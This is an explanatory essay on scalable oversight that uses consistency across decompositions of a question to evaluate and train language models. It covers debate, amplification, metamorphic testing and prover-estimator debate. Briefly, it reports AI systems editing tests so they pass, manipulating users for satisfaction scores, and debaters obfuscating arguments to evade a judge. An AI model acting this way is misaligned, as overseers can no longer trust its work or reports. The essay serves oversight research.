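# Consistency across alternative decompositions as an evaluation and training signal

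## One question, several ways of splitting it

An AI system is consistent across alternative decompositions if its answers to a question agree whether a person asks the question whole or breaks it into smaller questions in any of several ways. The systems studied are mostly language models, and their answers to the same question often disagree. People can notice a disagreement without knowing the correct answer, which makes it useful to researchers in scalable oversight, who study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. Some of these researchers propose evaluating models by their disagreements, and others propose training models to stop disagreeing with themselves.

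### Answers that nobody can grade

To grade a model, an evaluator normally compares its answers with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by who or what could grade them. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither can score a plan for a country's economic policy or for the security of a large computer network, because one person can't do the task or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for the outcome is slow (they estimate ten years for a public transit system). Measuring something easier is risky, since a system that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction may end up manipulating them. As a current example of this problem, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026)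 reports that when software engineering training environments contain small configuration mistakes, AI systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass and leave the actual problem unsolved.

A good overall record doesn't help much in judging a single answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that anyone can see who won a chess game, so a program far stronger than any human can prove its strength by playing, but no human can tell whether a particular move was a mistake. The same difficulty arises with systems that aren't superhuman. Nobody can grade a forecast before the event, and if a judge keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicted another crime, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right.

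### Splitting as a remedy

People who can't check the answer to a whole question may be able to check the answers to its parts. A decomposition, or split, is a set of smaller questions whose answers combine under a stated rule into an answer to the original question. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives the simple example of a question about which harbour contains the island where an Australian television show was filmed. When the model answers the whole question at once, its direct answer is Sydney Harbour. In the split, the first subquestion is where the show was filmed (Cockatoo Island), and the second is which harbour Cockatoo Island is in. The composed answer, which comes from the subquestions, is also Sydney Harbour. In this case the two answers agree and are correct, and a person who knows nothing about the show could look up each step.

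Two proposals from 2018 turn this idea into a training method. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person who doesn't know the answer to a question asks a model a series of subquestions and uses the replies to write an answer. For a choice between two transit designs, the person might ask which one is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong. The model then trains on the original question and the person's final answer, so that it learns to give roughly the same answer directly, without the subquestions. The improved model assists in the next round, on harder questions. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which saves human time. In the experiments, a hand-written program split the questions in five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers,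 but Christiano and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether people can split real tasks.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. One debater gives the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, because they add up to the total. The opponent points out a wrong count, the first debater splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In a small experiment, the judge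 was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels.

The prime-number check works because a false total is inconsistent with two true halves. It is unclear how far this applies outside arithmetic. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep splitting tasks as they grow more complex, and they describe a case where every part is fine but the whole is not. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group. It can ask a guest for preferences, find a place that suits everyone, and book a table. If it books first and looks for the overlap afterwards, the group ends up with a table at every restaurant that anyone mentioned. Stating in advance how the parts should be combined guards against this, but we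 have no such rule for the transit designs, and Christiano and colleagues accept that combining the subanswers requires value judgments.

Some tasks may not divide well at all. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 AI safety course, mentions the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat an online crowd of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters. It also notes that a model can miss the plot of a book if it builds its summary from summaries of single pages. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises what looks like the more serious difficulty. The original theory of debate treats the AI's advantage as computing power, whereas it probably lies more in facts about the universe that people haven't learned. Splitting a question shortens a long computation, but it doesn't obviously help with a subquestion whose answer no human knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward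 Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements over four games in which debate did better than the other oversight methods, though every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

Amplification also doesn't guarantee that two equally sensible people would reach the same answer, however strong the system is. One person chooses the subquestions, and the other would have chosen different ones.

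### Three routes to one probability

Suppose a city is building a rail line, and let P be the event that the line opens by the end of next year. An evaluator asks a model for the probability of P, and the model gives 0.30.

The evaluator then splits the question on Q, the event that the city council votes extra money for the line this spring. Either Q happens or it doesn't, so the probability of P is the sum of two terms:

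Pr(P) = Pr(Q) × Pr(P | Q) + Pr(not Q) × Pr(P | not Q)

Here Pr(P | Q) is the probability of P given that Q happens. A colleague prefers to split on R, the event that the tunnel crew breaks through before June, and uses the same rule with R in place of Q. The model answers all the subquestions.

| Route | The model's answers | Resulting figure for P |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Pr(P) = 0.30 | 0.30 |
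| Split on Q | Pr(Q) = 0.5, Pr(P given Q) = 0.6, Pr(P given not Q) = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 |
| Split on R | Pr(R) = 0.2, Pr(P given R) = 0.9, Pr(P given not R) = 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |

The rule is a theorem of probability and holds for any Q and R, so at most one of the three figures can be right. This assumes that today's evidence supports one particular probability for P. Even without that assumption, the seven numbers are incoherent, which means that a bettor who trades against them can be sure to win. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses bets of this kind to test models.

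The disagreement doesn't show which numbers are wrong. If 0.30 is right, each split contains at least one wrong number, but there are many candidates. The split on Q would come down to 0.30 if either Pr(Q) were lowered from 0.5 to 0.25 or Pr(P | Q) from 0.6 to 0.4. A composed answer can also be right by luck. If the correct values for the split on Q were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, the model would have two of its three numbers wrong and still get the correct answer of 0.40.

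Real models give inconsistent answers in much this way. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models multi-step factual questions, both directly and split into subquestions. They checked every split by hand to ensure that correct subanswers would lead to the correct final answer. Even for the most accurate models in the test, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement between the direct answer and the one built from subanswers reached only 59.7% on one of the six question sets.

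### Rewording is not splitting

A question's framing is the wording and context in which someone asks it, which can vary while the question itself is meant to stay the same. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a pair of prompts about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In one, the user asks the model to find it. In the other, the user says they got 14 and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 7 under both framings, so if the model confirms 14, the framing has changed its answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats this sensitivity to framing, style and surrounding context as a key problem with current models. People are sensitive to framing too. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it.

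Researchers would like models to show invariance, which means giving the same answer however someone frames or splits the question. But tests of framing and splitting can go wrong in different ways. A framing test compares two answers to the same question. A splitting test asks the model different questions and uses the composition rule to combine the answers into an answer to the original, so the evaluator can introduce an error by splitting the question incorrectly. Suppose an evaluator divides the rail question into the case where the council approves the money and the case where it votes the money down. This omits the case where the council postpones the vote, so a mismatch with the direct answer may be the evaluator's fault and not the model's. This is why the hand-checking by Madhwal and colleagues matters. Each subquestion also has its own framing, so an apparent conflict between the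 split on Q and the split on R could come from a leading phrase in one of the subquestions.

In return, a split gives the evaluator more to check. If two framings produce 7 and 14, the evaluator can only compare the two answers. The split on Q also produces a separate claim about the council vote, and someone who knows the council can judge whether 0.5 is reasonable.

### What to do with the disagreement

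The most cautious way to use 0.30, 0.40 and 0.26 is as a warning of error. A consistency check tests whether answers to related questions have the relation to each other that the correct answers must have, and a set of answers that fails is called a violation. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but, as Fluri and colleagues stress, not which one. The evaluator can then look further or decline to rely on the model. Madhwal and colleagues automated the second option by substituting "I don't know" whenever the direct and composed answers conflicted, and this identified wrong answers better than standard measures of uncertainty did. Passing the check doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a model that gave 0.26 by all three routes would pass even if 0.26 were wrong.

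Someone who needs a number today may prefer to combine the answers. Ensembling over decompositions means answering the question through several splits, then averaging the results or taking a vote. The plain average of the three figures is 0.32. Averaging helps when the splits err in different directions, because some of the error cancels. If all three rest on the same mistaken belief about how fast the tunnel is progressing, the average will contain that mistake too.

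The most ambitious use is consistency training, which changes a model so that its answers to related inputs agree, without labels showing which answer is right. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for doing much more of it, because many faults can't be seen by looking at one answer at a time. For example, a reply that flatters the user can look reasonable until one sees what the model tells a user with the opposite opinion. One training objective they describe adds an ordinary performance score to a consistency score with an adjustable weight. They keep the performance score because consistency alone has trivial solutions.

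*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reached a trivial solution. Trained only to give matching answers to reworded questions about medical images, the model ended up answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Anyone with some correct answers can easily detect that failure. Africa and Mani found a subtler pattern in models to which they had deliberately given particular faults. Consistency training generally reduced the models' tendency to exploit loopholes in their tasks, but it made them more inclined to agree with users who were wrong.

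Suppose training brings all three routes in the rail line example into agreement. They could agree on 0.30, if Pr(Q) and Pr(R) both move to 0.25. They could also agree on 0.40, if Pr(R) rises to 0.375, or on 0.26, if Pr(Q) falls to 0.15, with the direct answer moving to match in either case. All three outcomes satisfy the check equally well. If the evidence supports 0.40 and training settles there, it corrects two wrong figures without anyone supplying the right one. If training settles on 0.26 instead, all three figures are wrong, and the evaluator has lost both the one correct figure and the disagreement that warned of an error. The question about the whole approach is therefore whether removing the disagreement recovers a correct answer or hides an error.

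## Finding errors when the right answer is unknown

Before people can repair a disagreement or train it away, they have to find it and be sure that it proves an error. In the rail line example, a theorem of probability required the three figures to match. Fluri and colleagues extend this approach to any rule a person can check, and they tested it on chess positions, forecasts and court cases.

### A rule for questions and a rule for answers

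Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup. A team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it gives 40%, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues write such a rule in two parts, a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers. (In the rail line example these letters stood for events.) The rule must guarantee that whenever P holds between some inputs, Q holds between their correct answers. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

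P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the football case, P is the relation "the first event can't happen without the second", and Q is the relation "the first probability is no higher than the second". A person must be able to check both relations but doesn't need to know any correct answer. If P holds and the model's answers fail Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the correct answers satisfy Q. As with the rail line figures, this doesn't show which one.

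In the simplest case, invariance, P means that two inputs are versions of the same question, and Q means that their answers match. The scheme also covers splits, where P means that a set of subquestions forms a valid split of the original question, and Q means that the answers satisfy the composition rule.

A single violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent requires ruling out violations on every possible input, which is computationally very hard for most rules.

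A set of checks is sound if every violation reveals a real error, and complete if every error produces a violation. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose soundness, using rules that hold without exception and accepting that these would miss many errors. A looser rule, such as one requiring similar sentences for similar crimes, would flag more suspicious cases, but someone would have to decide whether each one is an error. They expect that evaluators may have to accept this extra work as models improve and clear violations become rare. Even a strict rule can flag a false error if the evaluator is wrong that P holds. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to reword some of their questions and checked the results by hand, but they concede that a few rewordings might describe a slightly different event.

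### The debt to software testing

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call anything that can verify a program's output an oracle. Liu, Kuo and colleagues write in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* that the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or the available one takes too many resources to use.

Segura, Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 12, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a bug. This method is called metamorphic testing, and the rule relating the two inputs and their outputs is called a metamorphic relation. The name comes from a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu,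 which they put online in 2020 as *Metamorphic Testing*. They proposed the method as a way to generate new test cases from ones that a program had already passed, and its usefulness for the oracle problem became clear later.

A faulty program can still pass a consistency check, for example by returning 0 for every input. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They apply it in a new setting, where the correct answer is unavailable. A tester could look up the sine of 12 with some effort, but nobody can look up the true value of most chess positions.

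### Chess positions

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that plays chess at a superhuman level. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move will win). Fluri and colleagues looked for positions that should get the same rating and didn't, using four checks that a novice can follow:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result. The rating should stay the same, apart from the change of sign when the other player's turn comes.
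- Recommended moves: the rating assumes best play, so it should also survive the move that Leela itself considers strongest.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black exchange set-ups, with everything else about the game unchanged, the position is equivalent.
- Board transformations: pawns and castling are the only things in chess that depend on direction. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

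Each of the first three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The fourth needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so it used 200,000 randomly generated positions in which both players had the same four pieces. The table shows the share of positions in which the two ratings differed by more than each threshold.

| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
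|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Small differences were common, but large ones were very rare. About 180 of the pawnless boards (0.09%) showed a difference greater than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win. Small differences are least informative for recommended moves, because a game becomes slightly more predictable with every move and the rating may legitimately shift a little. In one large failure, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move gave White an opportunity for checkmate, and once it was played, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

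More computation reduced failures, but less than proportionally. Leela examines possible continuations before it rates a position, and Fluri and colleagues varied how many. When they raised the number eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

Fluri and colleagues also compared two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman program. One rates positions with a neural network and the other with older formulas that chess experts wrote by hand. When both had enough search to match Leela's strength, the version with the older formulas was more consistent on most measures. But it needed far more search to reach that strength, and with the same amount of search as the neural version, it was about as inconsistent or more so. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than a well-trained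 evaluation does. A weak program can also be consistent in its mistakes, so a more consistent program isn't necessarily a stronger one.

### Forecasts

The forecasting experiment used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 questions with 1,220 variants and took the median of several replies to each. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

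| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Four wordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for five successive years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
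| Bayes' rule | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the monotonicity test, for instance, the models forecast the men's 100-metre world record in various years up to 2040. A record can't get slower, but the models' forecasts sometimes did. The Bayes' rule check comes closest to comparing decompositions. Both sides of the equation P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) equal the probability that A and B both happen, so the check compares two ways of estimating the same probability.

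GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except that last one. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks might keep exposing errors even as models improve. This seems plausible, but the 58.8% is partly due to the scoring. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the 0.2 threshold. A model would reach it if its answers implied a 30% chance of both events by one route and 26% by the other. On the negation check, the two probabilities would have to add up to 0.2 more or less than 1. Later work on forecasting measures violations by how much a bettor could win from them, which puts different checks on a common scale.

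Chance explains only a small part of the failures. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words, about 6% of the sets of answers were strong violations, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

Fluri and colleagues then tried to make the models more consistent through instructions alone, telling each model to write down the opposite of the question first and make sure that its two answers added up to 1. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrasing and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo also got better at negation and worse at paraphrasing, though it improved on Bayes' rule. The samples were small (51 sets of questions for Bayes' rule), and the researchers conclude only that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix the others. If a model is trained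 on some of these checks, passing them may therefore be weak evidence that it would pass the rest.

### Court cases

In the first legal experiment, a small language model trained on legal texts was given the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the court would find a human rights violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, and only when the model had been close to 50%. Fluri and colleagues then looked inside the model to find which fact carried the most weight, and reworded that one. This flipped half of the predictions of no violation and 7% of the predictions of a violation.

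In the second experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether a judge should release a suspect on bail. They took 1,560 real criminal records and made ten altered versions of each, five better and five worse (for example, with more earlier offences). In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but did not refuse it when the record was made worse. Most of these changes involved the answer "undecided", and only ten were between yes and no. The rate was probably low because each record contained only a few facts, so the model could follow a simple rule.

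A sound check needs a rule that holds without exception. Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years, but it is possible, if unlikely, that beyond some point another conviction lowers that risk. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked about bail instead. Granting bail because someone has committed more crimes is illogical, whatever the risk of reoffending.

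### Who chooses the related questions

The failure rates above describe systems from 2023 and depend on how the evaluators picked their questions. The forecasting experiment used a fixed list of questions, which allows fair comparisons between models but also lets developers prepare for the test. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 partly on questions it had written itself. They think this made the test easier, if anything, so GPT-4's true error rate may be higher.

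Random sampling, as in the main chess experiment, estimates how often failures occur among positions of a certain kind, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If 0.01% of positions produce a failure, an evaluator has to try 10,000 positions on average to find one.

Another approach is to search for test cases on which the model fails. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random chess positions, keeps those on which Leela's ratings disagree most, and repeatedly combines and alters them. It doesn't need access to Leela's inner workings. They report that it found up to nine times as many failures as random search with the same number of positions. The gain was confined to large failures. At the lowest threshold, random search had a failure rate of 15.0%, against about 9% for the genetic algorithm. The experiment on human rights cases was also adversarial in a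 sense, since the evaluators deliberately targeted the fact on which the model relied most. Adversarial tests give a better idea of the worst that could happen, which may be what evaluators need to know about a system that makes important decisions, but they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

In debate, the opponent can be another AI system with the same knowledge as the one being examined. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes a 2019 test of this idea by a team at OpenAI, with people in place of the AIs. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, and a judge who didn't understand the problem had to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

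The dishonest debaters often escaped by being vague. One of the team's questions was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. A dishonest debater could make a claim about "the volume of the ice", counting the bubble in one round and leaving it out in a later one, as convenient. Neither statement would look wrong by itself.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. In the ice cube case, the honest debater would ask whether the volume includes the bubble. Unless the dishonest debater settles all the details in advance, which lets the honest debater attack the flaw, its copies will contradict it and the honest debater can quote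 the contradiction to the judge. This is a consistency check in which an opponent who knows the subject chooses the related question. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team approximated the rule, for example by having two people play each side.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Cross-examination works if the honest debater knows which part of the argument to question. The theory of debate ensures this by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that real debates could fail because the honest debater doesn't know which part to question, a problem they called obfuscated arguments.

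Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and finding the factors of such numbers is so hard that encryption systems depend on it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two supporting claims: it has no prime factor below some value X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, and a debater who could do that in every round could factor the number. Splitting the range again produces the same problem with smaller ranges. Unlike the opponent in the earlier example about counting primes, who could always point to the wrong half, the honest debater here is in the same position as an evaluator who has found a violation but can't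 tell which answer caused it.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because the dishonest debater can accuse an honest long argument of containing a hidden mistake, and the honest debater may be unable to show that it doesn't. Inspecting steps at random rarely helps the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, since almost every step in the dishonest argument is also correct. If one of a thousand steps is false and the judge has time to check twenty, random inspection finds the false one 2% of the time.

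Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, since an honest debater could explain to the judge why testing for primes is easier than finding factors. They worried more about their physics questions, because they thought they could build an argument of this kind for every one of them. To do so, a debater picks many claims that each support the wrong answer, sound like something an honest person would say, and have about an even chance of being true. Many of the claims will be false, but the debater won't know which. They concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search or can survive a few errors.

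The honest debater also can't always write out the whole argument. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short enough for an AI to judge can become too long to write out when broken into steps that a human can judge. Debaters therefore try to follow a single path through the argument, and who picks that path matters a great deal.

### Betting on where the error is

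Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the task so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
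2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among them.
3. The rules of the debate compare the old probability with the one that the new probabilities imply. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

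In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. The stakes also rise each round, so an estimator that gains by lying early loses more when the prover catches it later. Step 3 compares a direct answer with a composed one and rewards the prover for predicting the mismatch.

To see how this handles obfuscation, suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. One is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent, and they imply that the main claim is false. The prover must now challenge one of them. If it says that 90% is too low for some subclaim, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 because the subclaim is true and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

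This depends on the estimator knowing roughly as much as the prover. A prover who secretly knew which subclaim was false could avoid it and win 0.1 every time. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarizes the first version, Irving says that the guarantee wouldn't hold if the prover were a much stronger model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, which they also call soundness and completeness, though here the terms refer to who wins the debate. Soundness means that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward low. Completeness means that an honest prover can earn a reward whatever the estimator does, under two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion in its own split correctly. The split must also be stable, meaning that if each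 subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. Removing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority fails with certainty, so ρ is 4. For the ten subclaims that must all be true, picking one at random to be false gives each a 10% chance of being false and the main claim fails with certainty, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates in the first case and 100,000 in the second, and the second is no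 better than picking subclaims at random.

So an honest argument in which every step matters tends to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and rejecting both is safer. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version, praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in which she and Christiano had found the problem. She seems right, since the protocol stops a dishonest debater from gaining by obfuscation but doesn't help the long honest arguments that look the same to win.

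The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and repaired in a version dated July 2026. The repaired proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no usable way to build one, because the construction needs the correct answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

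The remaining issue is where stable arguments would come from. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested, under the earlier definition, that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. Someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and they admit they don't know whether a human could. If all the favourable drug studies used data from the same hospital, for example, a single mistake there could overturn every one of them.

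## Comparing a direct answer with one built from parts

Prover-estimator debate compares a direct answer with a composed one in every round, but it needs two trained AI systems and a human judge. Researchers can make a simpler version of the comparison with one ordinary language model and a few questions. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, use the question "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", which splits into three smaller ones. The check goes as follows:

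1. Ask the model the whole question and record its direct answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask the first subquestion: "When did World War 2 end?"
3. Insert the reply into the second subquestion, "Who was President at …?", and ask that.
4. Insert the new reply into the third subquestion, "Who was …'s wife?" The reply is the composed answer.
5. Compare the two final answers.

Suppose the direct answer is Eleanor Roosevelt, while the steps give September 1945, then Harry Truman, then Bess Truman. The two answers conflict, and here the direct one is wrong because Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, before the war ended.

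A model can make this mistake even if it knows every fact it needs. To answer directly, it has to work out the date and the President without writing them down. *Operadic consistency* cites an explanation by Biran and colleagues (2024), who examined models' internal computations as they answered two-step questions. A language model processes its input in a fixed series of layers, and it sometimes finishes the first step so late that too few layers remain for the second.

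### Earlier versions of the check

Press and colleagues (2023) called this problem the compositionality gap. The gap is how often a model gets a whole question wrong even when it answers all the parts correctly. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. The result also describes performance across a set of questions, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer can be trusted.

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the present check with what it calls compositional consistency. For example, a model that names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film of 2022 should give the same runtime whether someone asks about that title or about "the best movie of 2022". The paper reports poor consistency in several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. But its definition still depends on the ground truth.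 It counts a model as inconsistent if the model gives a wrong subanswer and reaches the same final answer anyway, so the evaluator has to know which subanswers are wrong. The newer checks compare only the final answers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) studied whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model reached its answer. In their factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, where it can't see the other steps. This separation also matters for a consistency check, because a model that sees the whole question may guess the final answer first and then choose subanswers that lead to it. The answer built from parts would then agree with the direct answer but add almost no evidence.

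### Splits that change the question

The check assumes that the subquestions together are equivalent to the original question. Even the First Lady example meets this condition only if the subquestions are worded carefully. If the model answers "1945" to the first subquestion, it is correct, but two men were President that year. It can then defensibly name Roosevelt and end up with Eleanor Roosevelt. The last step also assumes that the First Lady is the President's wife. James Buchanan never married, and his niece acted as First Lady, so the same split would fail on a question about 1858.

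*Operadic consistency* describes an actual case of a false alarm. The model was asked which mythology the city where the sculptor Eutychides was born is part of, and it correctly answered "Greek mythology". When the question was split, the model correctly gave his birthplace as Sicyon. But the person who wrote the split had left the word "mythology" out of the second subquestion, "What is Sicyon a part of?", and the model answered with the region, Corinthia.

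A useful way to test a split is to assume every subanswer is correct and check whether the final answer must be correct too. The Eutychides split fails this test because "Corinthia" correctly answers the second subquestion. It also helps to state the type of answer each step should return. Bottman and Richardson label the blanks in their questions with types such as time, place and person. Labeling the second answer as a mythology would have ruled out "Corinthia", which is a region.

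Madhwal and colleagues built their splits with both safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash either put existing human-written steps into a fixed format or wrote new ones, with a stated answer type for each step. Later steps used placeholders for earlier answers, so the wording couldn't give away a name that the model being tested was supposed to find. The researchers checked every split by hand, as described earlier, and removed 55 of 1,488 questions that were ambiguous, had answers that changed over time or had faulty splits. The resulting test is cleaner than one an evaluator would have in ordinary use.

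To see whether a model could write the splits without this help, they had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, produce 120 of them and judged 103 (86%) valid. The remaining 14% is a high error rate compared with how rarely the best models give inconsistent answers. On one of the study's question sets, GPT-5.1's direct and composed answers differed in only about 6% of cases when the splits were sound. If 14% of the splits were faulty and most of the faults changed the final answer, false alarms would outnumber real inconsistencies.

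A third source of splits is the model's own written reasoning. This suits models that reason at length before they answer, and the evaluator doesn't have to write the splits. However, the split then comes from the same system as the answer it is supposed to test.

### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson measured how well the check tracks accuracy. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures for operations that, like a question with blanks, take several inputs and return one output. They tested twelve models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used 403 to 625 questions from each of four public datasets, and human annotators had split each question into two steps. The models received a passage containing the information they needed for MuSiQue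 and DROP, but had to rely on memory for HotpotQA and StrategyQA.

Models whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate. The correlation between a model's agreement rate and its accuracy was 0.86 on DROP, 0.92 on HotpotQA and 0.94 on the other two sets. The researchers fitted a line to eleven of the twelve models and used it to predict the accuracy of the remaining one from its agreement rate alone. The predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average and by 13.1 in the worst case.

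Part of this relationship is unavoidable. Two correct answers always agree, so a model that often gets questions right by both routes must have a high agreement rate. The prediction method also needs graded answers from the other eleven models on the same questions to fit its line. It could save the work of grading a new model on an old test, but it can't be used on questions that nobody can grade.

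The correlations also depend on what counts as agreement. Most answers in DROP are numbers, and the researchers treated "five" and "5" as the same answer. When they used the official scoring, which treats them as different, the correlation on DROP fell from 0.86 to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant. I still trust the more lenient scoring, since "five" and "5" mean the same thing. When another language model judged both agreement and correctness, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

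### Comparison with repeated sampling

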